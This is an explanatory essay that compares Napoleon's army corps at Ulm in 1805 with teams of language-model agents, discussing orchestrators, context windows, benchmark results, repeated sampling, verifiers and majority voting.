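# Orchestrating many language-model agents: the comparison with Napoleon's army corps

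## The army corps and the team of language-model agents

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever writing it receives, which lets it answer questions, write software and follow instructions. Developers now also run these models in teams, a practice usually called orchestration. One copy of a model divides a task, other copies carry out the parts, and the first copy combines their results. Each copy costs money to run, so anyone who pays for a team will want to know what it gives them that a single copy would not.

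Between 1800 and 1805 Napoleon Bonaparte regrouped the French army into corps, formations of infantry, cavalry and artillery that could each march and fight alone for about a day. In October 1805 these corps trapped an Austrian army at Ulm, on the Danube, and captured it with very little fighting, although the French carried much the same weapons as the Austrians. The new organization seems to have got much more out of the same kind of soldier. Orchestrating language-model agents is similar in that someone rearranges the models without changing them. Whether the comparison is useful depends on what the corps did at Ulm and what the equivalent would be for a team of models.

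### The corps

Under Frederick the Great, the Prussian king whose wars were the model for the mid-eighteenth century, an army had no permanent unit larger than a regiment. It generally moved together along one road and had to stay near the depots that supplied its food. Generals kept the army together because an enemy could destroy scattered regiments one by one. But this made it slow and its destination easy to guess, and an opponent who did not want to fight could usually avoid battle, as the American officer James Wasson explains in *The Development of The Corps D'Armée And Its Impact on Napoleonic Warfare*.

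French officers had been working on the problem since the Seven Years' War (1756–63), when Marshal Broglie marched his troops in separate divisions. Pierre de Bourcet, who ran the French school for staff officers, taught in a manuscript of about 1771 that a general should spread his columns over twenty-five or thirty miles, each no more than a march from the next. The enemy would then try to guard every point and be weak at all of them. But Bourcet wanted a column to halt at each crossroads until its neighbor had drawn level, and he thought the method risky on open plains, according to Wasson (1998), in *Innovator or Imitator*. The Comte de Guibert, who published a treatise in 1772, asked for permanent and equal divisions. His divisions had no cavalry, and as a rule he wanted the advance guard no more than a mile and a half ahead of the columns.

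The next step was to add the missing arms. Durham's *The Command and Control of the Grand Armee* (2009) dates the first official adoption of the corps to 1794 and mentions trials by General Moreau. Napoleon made the corps permanent in March 1800 and had the whole system working by 1805. A corps was then a small army that could do on its own most of what a large one does. It had two to four divisions of infantry with their guns, a brigade or division of light cavalry, further artillery, engineers and a staff. The historian Andrew Roberts, quoted in Isegoria's *Napoleon pioneered an operational level of warfare* (2025), also lists sections for intelligence, transport, food, pay and medical care.

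The distance between corps on the march depended on how long one corps could survive alone. Durham writes that officers of the time reckoned no enemy could overwhelm about 28,000 men of all arms within a day. A corps that ran into the whole enemy army therefore had only to hold on until its neighbors arrived, provided they were no more than a day's march away. Napoleon put the figure at 25,000 to 30,000 men and remarked that such a corps, if well commanded, could also avoid a fight. Each corps needed every arm because infantry without cavalry cannot scout far ahead or hide its march, and Guibert had to keep his divisions close together.

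Real corps varied in size much more than the rule suggests. The National Interest's *What Napoleon Can Teach Western Land Forces About Winning Hybrid Wars* (2018) gives the historian Gunther Rothenberg's figures for 1805: 41,000 men in the IV Corps, 24,000 in the VI, and around 14,000 in the VII, half the number the rule prescribes.

Separate roads also solved the problem of food. Each corps foraged in its own district, taking supplies from the farms and towns along its way. The army that marched to the Danube in 1805 carried only eight days' rations, which officers gave out only when the enemy was near. A single column could hardly have lived this way, because the land along one road does not grow enough to feed a whole army.

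The commander of a corps worked under what soldiers now call mission orders. Napoleon set the objective and the general line of advance, and the commander chose how to march and fight. If he heard guns and had no orders to the contrary, he marched towards them. This freedom did not weaken central control. Napoleon took no advice from his staff, whose chief, Marshal Berthier, told Marshal Ney in 1807 that nobody knew the emperor's thoughts and that their duty was to obey. The staff's job was to move information. In Durham's account, reports from the corps began to come in around midnight. Napoleon got up, read them over his maps and settled the day's marches. The orders went out at about three in the morning, normally in several copies by different routes, and each courier had to get a receipt. Each corps had a staff with the same functions as the one at headquarters.

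### Ulm, October 1805

In 1805 Austria, Russia and Britain joined in a war against France. Austria expected the main French attack in Italy and sent its largest army there. Another army of about 72,000 men, under Archduke Ferdinand and General Karl Mack, moved into Bavaria in September to wait for some 70,000 Russians. The plan required the Russians to arrive before Napoleon did. Kutuzov, who led the first Russian troops, had averaged six miles a day on his march from Poland.

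The French were on the Channel coast and in Holland, where they had been preparing to invade England. By Durham's figures, five of the seven corps, about 120,000 men, covered some 500 miles to the German frontier in 30 days. That is 27 kilometers a day, close to the average of 30 that Wasson gives for the campaign. At the Rhine the army stood on a front of almost 140 miles, from Strasbourg to Mainz. The historian David Chandler argued that Napoleon "contributed little new" to the ideas of Bourcet and Guibert. Wasson's reply rests mostly on this difference in scale, because Bourcet had been thinking of distances of thirty miles, in mountains.

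The crossing of the Rhine began on 24 and 25 September. Murat's cavalry and the V Corps under Lannes made a show of coming through the Black Forest, west of Ulm, which was the traditional French route into the region, and Mack looked that way. The other corps crossed farther north and, from 2 October, wheeled south towards the Danube behind him. As they closed in, their front shrank from over 200 kilometers to 90. Seven corps at equal intervals would have stood about 33 kilometers apart at the start, roughly a day's march, and 15 at the end. (The intervals were not equal, and the VII Corps was still on its way across France, so these figures only give the scale.)

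After crossing the river, the corps took on separate tasks. The I and III Corps marched to Munich and the river Isar to hold off the Russians. The II and IV Corps turned back west and closed the road to the Tyrol. Ney, Lannes, Murat and the Imperial Guard advanced on Ulm, while the VII Corps moved up to block any escape to the west.

It nearly went wrong on the north bank, where one division of Ney's corps, under General Dupont, met 25,000 Austrians while the rest of the army was across the river. Dupont counterattacked repeatedly, did the Austrians a lot of damage and eventually withdrew. Over the following days, he and Murat kept them from breaking out. A single division, well below the size in Napoleon's rule, had held long enough. Wasson credits this to the older divisional system and two years of training, not to the corps.

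Ferdinand escaped, though Murat's cavalry destroyed the detachment that went with him. Mack surrendered with about 30,000 men on 20 October (some accounts say the 19th). The French took up to 60,000 prisoners in the whole campaign. Wasson quotes a French soldier who said the emperor was fighting this campaign with his men's legs instead of their bayonets.

Organization was not the only possible cause of this, but we can more or less rule out weapons. Riley, in *Napoleon as a General*, considers the technology of 1815 little different from that of a hundred years before. The ordinary infantryman on either side had a smooth-bore, muzzle-loading musket that he could fire two or three times a minute, though field guns had become easier to move. The countryside had changed rather more. Durham points to better roads, better maps and a rural population large enough to feed passing troops. Any army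 could use the roads and maps, but the French also had the semaphore telegraph, which Durham describes as a chain of signal stations that could send one sign the 150 miles from Paris to Lille in five minutes in good weather.

Napoleon had fewer men than the coalition as a whole, but more than Mack. The five corps that Durham counts alone had 120,000 men against Mack's 72,000, and conscription had already given France a large army. The corps system got this larger force into Bavaria while the Russians were still on the road. That was a real achievement of organization, but it is not the same as beating an equal force with equal means.

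Training is harder to rule out as a cause of the victory at Ulm. From 1803 to 1805 the army drilled in camps around Boulogne. Quinn, writing for the Warfare History Network, describes regular exercises for battalions and divisions and, on Sundays, an exercise for a whole corps, in which infantry, cavalry and artillery learned for the first time to fight together. The Austrians and Russians never trained in units larger than a regiment. Because the new structure and the new training took hold in the same two years, we can't tell from Ulm which one led to the victory. Corps that had never practised might have lost each other on their separate roads.

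DiMichele's *Napoleon Revisited* (2023) barely mentions the corps and attributes Napoleon's victories to study, planning and speed. The National Interest's account credits the victory at Ulm mostly to the autonomous corps and Napoleon's skill as a commander. The corps deserve the credit for speed, at least, because no amount of planning could move 120,000 men down a single road at 30 kilometers a day and feed them when they arrived.

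### Needing less information

The military historian Martin van Creveld attributed Napoleon's success to how his army handled information. In *Command in War* (1985), he wrote that Napoleon's technical means were "not a whit more sophisticated than those of his opponents" and that the difference came from organization and doctrine. *Segment Your Forces*, a chapter on strategy, reprints the passage.

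Van Creveld starts from the fact that commanders generally know less than their task requires. One remedy is to process more information, with more couriers, more channels and a larger headquarters. He thought this inadequate and liable to be self-defeating, since the central staff grows in size and complexity with every channel it serves. The alternative is to need less information. A commander can do this by drastically simplifying the army, but an army kept in one block within sight of its general can do little, even though it requires few reports. The better way is to divide the task into parts and set up forces that can each deal with one part more or less independently. Van Creveld believed that these were the only options, and that the last had proved superior in virtually every case, whatever the technology of the day.

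At Ulm, the corps system reduced the amount of information headquarters needed. When a corps met an Austrian column, the corps commander dealt with it. Headquarters needed to know where he was and whether he was holding, but not where each of his battalions was. An army without corps would have had to send those details to headquarters, because nobody lower down would have had the cavalry, guns and authority to act on them.

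Van Creveld's conditions include that decisions should be made as low in the hierarchy as possible, which requires self-contained units at a fairly low level. Reports must travel regularly in both directions. Headquarters must also seek out information, as Napoleon's did with cavalry scouts, spies and an intelligence bureau, and people need informal contacts alongside the official ones. Even then, the commander must accept more uncertainty than he would have with his whole army in view, because for hours at a time he does not know what some of his men are doing. Dupont's division on the wrong bank of the Danube illustrates the risk.

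### From one agent to a team

A language model is limited less by a shortage of information than by a shortage of room for it. Suppose a museum owns 600 letters by a merchant, and a curator wants a table of every ship in them, with dates and ports. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text, so engineers surround it with software, called the harness, which provides tools (here one for opening a letter and one for saving a file) and carries out the model's requests. The harness passes on the curator's instruction, and the model requests letter 1. The harness opens the letter and adds its text to the instruction. The model then notes the ships and requests letter 2. An agent is a language model that works in a loop like this, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results until the task is done.

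Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, and the companies that sell access to models charge by the token. An agent's context window is the most text it can take into account at one time. If the letters average 500 words, they total 300,000 words, or about 400,000 tokens. If the window holds 200,000 tokens (the size differs from model to model), it fills up before the agent is halfway through the letters, because the instruction and the agent's notes also take up space. The harness then has to drop or summarize early letters to make room for later ones. When the agent reaches letter 580, which mentions a ship called the *Anna*, it no longer has the full text of letter 12, which it needs to determine whether this is the same *Anna*.

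A team gets around the limit by dividing the pile. The harness gives one agent, the orchestrator, an extra tool that starts another agent with a written instruction. The orchestrator sorts the letters by year into six batches of a hundred and starts a worker for each. Each worker has its own context window, which easily holds a batch of about 67,000 tokens. The window starts with only the instruction and whatever the harness adds, so the worker doesn't have anything the curator told the orchestrator that the orchestrator left out. When a worker finishes, it sends back only its table, say 2,000 tokens. The orchestrator therefore reads 12,000 tokens instead of 400,000, and merges the six tables into one. All seven agents may well be copies of the same model, differing only in what each has read.

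Each worker resembles a corps. It has a full set of tools, as each corps had infantry, cavalry and artillery, and it collects material from its own assigned portion, as a corps foraged along its own road. The orchestrator works with only a small part of the information, as van Creveld recommends.

The team has a similar weak point. Suppose the merchant called the same ship *Anna Maria* in 1821 and *Ann Mary* in 1826. Two workers each report the name in their letters correctly, but the merged table lists the ship twice. Neither worker had the other's letters, and the orchestrator had seen none. To find the error, the orchestrator must send questions back to the workers or have an agent reread some of the letters. A team's coordination overhead is the computation it uses for messages, waiting, merging and repeated work. A single agent could have used those tokens to read the letters.

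### Three meanings of "more"

The comparison suggests that better organization gets markedly more out of the same units. Experimenters can test this far more cleanly with agents than historians can with Napoleon's Ulm campaign. They can hold the model, the tools and the task fixed, run one agent and then a team, and repeat the experiment as often as the budget allows. Historians can't rerun the campaign with the same men in a single column. The lone agent's score is the single-agent baseline, which the team has to beat. But a team can beat one agent in quite different senses.

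The team may simply be faster. If one lot of letters takes ten minutes, a lone agent needs an hour for all six, while six workers in parallel need ten minutes plus the time for dividing and merging. The resulting table is the same, and the team probably costs more because of the overhead. Saving up to fifty minutes may not matter to the curator, but it may be what matters most to someone with a deadline.

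A harder test is whether the team produces a better result on a matched budget, meaning that the team and the single agent may use the same total computation. Say that the team's table has fewer errors, but that the team used two million tokens and the lone agent half a million. The division of labor may have helped, or the extra reading may have. The lone agent could have gone through the letters again with the million and a half that it never got. Only when the totals are equal, and the experimenter has repeated the trial often enough to exclude luck, does a difference in errors tell us something about organization. (There is still room for argument over what to equalize. Two setups can use the same number of tokens and differ in price, or in the time they take.)

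It is harder than it sounds to show that a team reached a result one agent could not reach at any budget. A lone agent that can save files can read the first lot, save a table, start again with an empty context window, go on to the second lot, and merge the six tables at the end. It does in sequence what the team did in parallel. An agent that keeps emptying its window is arguably a team working in shifts. Because the line between a single agent and a team is a matter of definition, it is useful to check what the experimenters in any published comparison let the single agent do.

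When a task changes while the work goes on, reaching several places sooner can produce a result that a single unit could not get at all. If Napoleon's army had closed the roads out of Ulm one at a time, the others would have stayed open in the meantime, however many men it had, and Mack might have escaped. A collection of letters does not change during the work, and neither does a mathematical problem, so if a team gets a result there that no single agent could ever have got, speed cannot be the reason.

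## One agent directing others, each with its own context

Claude, a family of language models, has a Research feature that takes a user's question, searches the web and writes a report with citations. It uses a team of agents much like the one that read the merchant's letters. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes the steps in unusual detail. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post that the article had ended his doubts about running several agents where one good prompt would usually do.

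### From question to report

Suppose a user asks for all the board members of the roughly seventy information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator first writes a plan that covers how hard the question is, which tools suit it, how many workers it needs and what each should do. It saves this plan in a memory outside its context window. The window holds 200,000 tokens and the harness cuts off anything beyond that, so without the saved copy the orchestrator could lose its record of which companies it had already assigned.

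The orchestrator then writes the assignments and starts the workers, usually three to five at a time. Each worker runs a search, reads the results, notes what is still missing and searches again, often using three or more tools at once. It sees only its own context window. When it has enough, it condenses its findings and sends them to the orchestrator, which combines the reports and checks for gaps. If no worker has found the boards of six companies, for example, the orchestrator can start another worker for those six or change the plan. This repeats until the orchestrator decides it has enough material.

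A separate agent adds the citations by searching the documents for the passage that supports each claim in the report. The orchestrator would have trouble doing this, since its context contains mostly the workers' summaries and not the web pages.

In the 2025 system, the orchestrator waits for every worker in a round to finish before doing anything else. This is simple to build, but one slow search holds up the whole team, and the orchestrator can't redirect a worker that has gone off course. Workers can't consult one another either. By July 2026, Anthropic was testing a version, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, in which workers run while the orchestrator does other things, can message any other agent, and stay available for new instructions after they finish. Each worker still sees only what the orchestrator has written for it, never the user's question.

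Other companies now sell similar teams. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documents a command that starts a group of named agents with a shared message board and a verifier, and the programming company Cursor divides its agents into planners and workers. Such teams are now often called *agent swarms*. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test for orchestrators, uses the term only for systems in which the orchestrator creates its workers during the task and gives them different roles and models, not for teams that a programmer designed beforehand.

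### Writing the assignment

A worker starts with little more than its instructions, so its results depend heavily on how well the orchestrator writes them. Anthropic says they should contain an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. If the task is to find companies' board members, a good assignment might name fourteen companies, ask for the current directors of each, recommend the latest notice of the shareholders' meeting as the source, and specify a table with company, name and role. It would also tell the worker not to research any other companies.

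Early versions of the orchestrator wrote much shorter instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The instruction fit all three searches equally well. Napoleon could give a corps commander just an objective and a line of advance because the commander knew the campaign and could hear his neighbor's guns.

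Early orchestrators also started fifty workers for simple questions, and some workers searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. The engineers responded by writing rules into the orchestrator's prompt, so some of what looks like the orchestrator's judgment is theirs. A simple fact gets one agent and three to ten tool calls (requests to use a tool), a direct comparison gets two to four workers with ten to fifteen calls each, and complex research may get more than ten workers. In the part of the prompt that Willison reprints, the engineers also tell the orchestrator to typically start three workers at once and to leave extensive tool calls to them.

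### What the 90 percent measures

On an internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent. This is a relative gain, so the score could have risen from 10 points to 19 or from 40 to 76. The team found the answers to the question about board members, but the single agent, which searched for one thing at a time, did not.

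The team also used many more tokens. By Anthropic's count, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. If those averages hold for the test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic also analyzed results on BrowseComp, a public test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and the number of tokens, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic concludes that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

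We can't tell from these figures whether the organization or the extra tokens made the difference, because the team had both. The 80% figure suggests it was the tokens, but it is a correlation from another test. It doesn't show that a single Opus 4 agent with four times the tokens would have caught up. That agent might not have been able to use them, because its context window would have filled long before. In that case, dividing the work made the extra token use possible, which seems to be roughly Anthropic's view. That would be a real benefit of organization, though a smaller one than "90% better" suggests, and a single agent with some other way around its window limit might get it too. To settle this, we would need to compare a team and a single agent using the same number of tokens.

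In the same analysis, switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger performance gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

### Reading more than one window holds

Dividing the reading works for web pages as it did for the merchant's letters. Five workers with windows of 200,000 tokens can hold up to a million tokens between them. The orchestrator decides beforehand what each worker will read, so no window fills up with material from other parts of the task, and it reads only the workers' reports. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 call this "context sharding", as opposed to truncation.

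The team loses detail this way, as with the ship that the merged table listed twice. Each worker has to judge what matters before anyone knows what the other workers have found, and what it leaves out is lost unless somebody asks for it. For this reason, some developers argue against dividing the context at all.

*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of the trade-off between a team of agents and a single model. It tested both on 102 questions about financial reports and academic papers, each with about eleven documents totaling 200,000 to 250,000 tokens. A full answer needed evidence from every document. In the team, one worker searched each document and a stronger model combined the findings. The team scored 58.1 out of 100, while a single model with a million-token window, which read everything at once, scored 68.0. The gap was at least twelve points on questions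 that depended on one fact somewhere in the documents. However, the team cost 38% as much as the single model.

Information lost in the workers' reports may not explain all of the missing ten points. The workers ran on a cheaper model and never read their documents in full. Each could make five searches and saw five passages at a time. A fairer comparison is probably with a single agent that searched all the documents in the same way, which scored only 32.8. But that agent was limited to ten rounds of searches, while eleven workers could make fifty-five between them.

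### Eighty tasks in one window

A crowded context window can reduce accuracy even before it is full. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements on batches of 5 to 80 small medical tasks. Each task asked for a research abstract, a detail from a hospital discharge note, or a dose calculation. In one arrangement, a single agent got the whole batch and all the tools. In the other, a simple orchestrator sent each task to its own worker, which had one tool, and then merged the replies. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from capitals and spaces.

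In pooled results from four models, the teams got 90.6% right with five tasks and 65.3% with eighty, while the single agents fell from 73.1% to 16.6%. With GPT-4.1 mini, the best of the models, both arrangements scored 96% with five tasks, but with eighty the team scored 91.4% and the single agent 33.9%. All four models were small or old, even for early 2026. Two of them, Llama 2 70B and Qwen3 8B, stopped partway through many of the large single-agent batches without returning a usable answer, so part of the drop may come from unfinished work rather than wrong answers.

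The team used fewer tokens than the single agent, the opposite of Anthropic's result. With GPT-4.1 mini, when the number of tasks rose sixteenfold, from five to eighty, the team's total also rose about sixteenfold, from 3,700 tokens to 60,000. The single agent's total rose 156-fold, from 25,000 to 3.9 million. This is probably because a harness normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and the study counted everything the model read. While the agent works on the eightieth task, it rereads the first seventy-nine. The single agent's running time also grew faster than the team's, from a third as long with five tasks to nearly three times as long with eighty.

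But a single agent could have done the eighty unrelated tasks one at a time, with an empty window for each, as it could with the letters. The study is good evidence for keeping unrelated material in separate windows, but not evidence that the windows must belong to different agents, unless the work has to be finished quickly.

### A strong orchestrator and cheap workers

If the orchestrator divides the task and interprets the results, its ability might matter more than the workers'. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, looked at this in teams of small models. Each team had one orchestrator and a few specialized workers, with limited communication between them. The tasks resembled those of GAIA, a test whose questions require web searches and other tools. The teams consistently beat much larger single models,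 even when those models also had the tools.

The experimenters also varied which agents could reason by writing out intermediate steps before acting. Scores rose most when the orchestrator reasoned, while reasoning by the workers helped little and sometimes lowered the score. The paper attributes the system's performance mainly to the orchestrator's capacity.

Anthropic found much the same with larger models when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 on an internal set of difficult searches. The orchestrator had no search tool, so its workers did all the searching. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers, the team scored 85.4% under an Opus 4.5 orchestrator and 66.5% under a Sonnet 4.5 orchestrator. Changing the workers under Opus made much less difference. The team scored 87.0% with workers running Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and 92.3% with Opus workers. (The small lead of Haiku workers over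 Sonnet workers is probably noise.) A single Opus agent scored 74.8%, higher than the team Sonnet led.

Even a very narrow form of orchestration can be too hard for a model. In one experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026), workers tried to improve on earlier solutions to open-ended programming problems. The orchestrator only chose which earlier solution the next worker should start from, and could not give the workers any ideas. MiniMax-M2.5 struggled with this choice, so the experimenters used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the orchestrator and kept MiniMax for the workers.

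This may be because a worker's mistake spoils one part of the result, while a bad division of the task spoils all of it. It therefore makes sense to use an expensive model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones as workers. A team's score also partly measures its orchestrator, which makes the workers' contribution hard to judge. Historians have the same difficulty separating Napoleon's contribution at Ulm from that of his corps.

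### Training a model to orchestrate

Anthropic steered its 2025 orchestrator with written instructions, whereas the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its orchestrator, using a method explained in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, found no other industrial system whose makers had disclosed this kind of training.

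The method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Here the model could use the ordinary tools, and it could also create workers and assign them parts of the task.

When an orchestrator and ten workers are trained together, it is hard to know which of them to credit, because some workers may be wrong when the final answer is right, and vice versa. Moonshot avoided this problem by training only the orchestrator. The workers were copies of a fixed earlier version of the model, and the training treated their reports as outside information, like search results. To save computation, Moonshot started with small workers and later moved to larger ones.

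The reward for an attempt has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 \, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 \, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result. With that term alone, an orchestrator tends to fall into what the report calls serial collapse, in which it does everything itself and never learns that workers could help. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ therefore rewards it for starting workers. But the orchestrator can earn that reward by starting many workers without dividing the task sensibly, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards workers' completed assignments. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, leaving only $r_{\text{perf}}$.

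Moonshot also limited how long an attempt could take, and counted the length in "critical steps". An attempt consists of stages, numbered $t$. For each stage the count includes the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest worker $i$:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start six workers, five of which need 20 steps and one 50. The stage takes 51 critical steps, although the agents take 151 steps in all. If the orchestrator gives half of the long assignment to a seventh worker, the longest assignment takes 25 steps and the stage takes 26. Splitting the short assignments as well would not reduce this further, because each half of the long one would still take 25 steps. Since the limit applies to time and not total computation, this training gives the orchestrator a reason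 to finish quickly but little reason to use less computation.

The training tasks were too large for one agent to finish easily within its step limit. They included broad searches, long documents and mass downloads. None of the prompts told the model to use workers. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training.

The finished system can run up to 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls. On BrowseComp it scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. On WideSearch, where agents gather long lists of facts from the web and lose points for both missing and wrong items, it scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7%. On Moonshot's own test, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%, about as large a gain as on BrowseComp, but the company had designed those tasks to reward splitting up the work.

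On WideSearch, the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and the speedup was greater for higher target scores. The announcement on the Kimi website also reports an 80% shorter running time in internal tests. According to its notes on the BrowseComp runs, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each worker up to 100, so ten workers could take a thousand steps in total. As with Anthropic's 90% figure, we can't tell how much of the higher score comes from the extra work.

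### When one agent clears its own window

The single agent that scored 60.6% had no way to free space in its context window. Kimi Team also tested one with a crude method called "discard-all", which deletes the accumulated history when the window gets too full so the agent can continue. That agent scored 74.9%. Discarding the history thus recovered 14.3 of the 17.8 points that separated the single agent from the team of agents.

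Later tests usually give the lone agent some help of this kind. Anthropic let a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent work for up to 10 million tokens by using compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier context and continues from the summary. On very hard questions, the agent did considerably better with 10 million tokens than with 1 million. This resolves part of the doubt about the 2025 test, because it shows that a lone agent can make good use of a much larger budget once it can clear its context window. The team, whose orchestrator could only start workers, scored 2.8 points higher than the single agent.

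Moonshot's next model, K2.6, can direct up to 300 workers over 4,000 steps. In a version that also accepts other people's agents, K2.6 reassigns the work when an agent stalls. The survey of orchestration training treats the worker and step counts as a description of what the product can run, not as a reproducible training result. On BrowseComp, the K2.6 team beat the single agent by 3.1 points, according to Kimi. Claude Opus 5's best team had the same margin over a single agent, but it consisted of a leader and nine other agents who all saw the full question. The Opus 5 team with separate instructions for each worker beat a single agent with 10 million tokens by 2.8 points.

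| Model | Best single agent on BrowseComp | Best team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.2% | 86.3% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 |

A difference of about three points is much smaller than the 17.8 points in the first comparison, and even these pairs did not run on matched budgets. But three points mean more near the top of the scale. The Opus 5 team removed about a third of the single agent's remaining errors, while the K2.5 team removed only about a seventh.

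Context windows have also grown. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has a million-token window. Kimi reports that K3, working alone, scored 91.2% on BrowseComp with compaction and 90.4% with no context management. Both scores are higher than the K2.6 team's. K3 is a larger and generally better model, so the window can't account for the whole improvement, but a single agent now does well on this test without the reading being split among several agents.

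The teams' advantage in speed has held up better. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, the team of ten was 5.9 times as fast on BrowseComp as the single agent with 10 million tokens. The testers calculated the times from token counts and the measured running time of the tools, so the figure excludes delays on the company's servers. The cost per question rose with the number of agents.

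## Combining many attempts at the same problem

A team can also leave the task whole and give every agent the same problem. This takes almost no coordination, because the agents work without contact until someone compares their answers. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

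$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an agent solves a problem once in twenty tries ($p = 0.05$), fifty copies have a 92% chance of solving it at least once. (One agent making fifty fresh attempts in a row has the same chance, but takes longer.)

Researchers call this chance "coverage". *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured it on SWE-bench Lite, a test in which models repair reported faults in real software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time repaired 43%. The gain from repeated attempts is large, but much smaller than the formula seems to imply. If every fault had a 15.9% chance of repair, ten attempts would fix 82% of them and 250 would fix practically all.

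The faults are not equally hard, so coverage on a whole test is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over problems with different values of $p$. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines coverage this way. If half the problems have $p = 0.1$ and the other half have $p = 0$, a single attempt still succeeds 5% of the time on average, but fifty attempts solve only about half the problems.

### Choosing among the attempts

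Fifty attempts that include a correct one are useful only if something can identify it. A verifier checks whether a piece of work is correct. Examples are a set of tests for a program and a proof checker for mathematics. Without a verifier, a user who picks one of the fifty answers at random is back to the 5% chance of success of a single attempt.

A selection method can miss many of the right answers that appear among the attempts, and adding more attempts may barely help. On 441 hard geometry problems in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with a right answer among the attempts from 60.3% to 68.9%. A selection method built on a trained verifier picked the right answer for 37.9% of the problems with 8 attempts and 38.0% with 16.

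A verifier that makes even a few mistakes sets a limit of its own. Say that a test passes every right solution and also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, and that the team hands in the first solution that passes. That solution is right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $p = 0.05$, this comes to 34% if the test lets through one wrong solution in ten, and 84% if it lets through one in a hundred. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula because extra attempts raise the chance that some solution passes, but not the chance that a passing solution is right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best number of attempts was often small for this reason.

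### Voting

Where there is no verifier, the agents can vote. Take three agents, a question with two possible answers, and a 60% chance that each agent is right. The majority is right if all three are right ($0.6^3 = 0.216$) or exactly two are ($3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$), which adds up to 65%. For any odd number $n$ of voters, the same sum is

$$\sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

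In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101.

By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when each agent is right less than half the time. If each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of eleven is right only 25% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

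When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. An answer that 30% of the agents give will usually come first if no wrong answer gets more than 10%. In general, voting returns whatever answer the model gives most often, and extra votes only make that outcome more certain. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), this is why the accuracy of voting levels off with more attempts while coverage, which depends on whether the model can produce the right answer at all, keeps rising.

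### Correlated errors

A vote among eleven copies reaches 75% only if each copy has the same 60% chance of being right on every problem. Suppose instead that the model is right 90% of the time on half the problems in a test and 30% of the time on the other half. The vote then gets nearly every problem right in the easier half but only 8% in the harder half, so it scores 54% overall, while one copy alone would still average 60%.

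Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes on the same problems, so their errors are correlated. The correlation $r$ between two agents' errors is 0 if a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, and 1 if they always fail together. In the example it is 0.375.

We can turn $r$ into a number of agents. If $N$ agents are each right with probability $p$ and err independently, the share of right votes has a variance (the usual measure of how much it fluctuates by chance) of $p(1-p)/N$. If every pair of agents has correlation $r$, the variance is $1+(N-1)r$ times as large. The effective team size is the number of fully independent agents that would give the same variance:

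$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula in the 1960s for surveys whose respondents come in groups of similar people. With $r = 0.3$, ten agents count as 2.7 independent ones, a hundred count as about three, and no number can count as more than $1/r$, or 3.3. The formula describes how much independent evidence a team has, which is only a rough guide to its score. The eleven copies above count as 2.3 agents, but two or three independent agents would have scored at least 60%.

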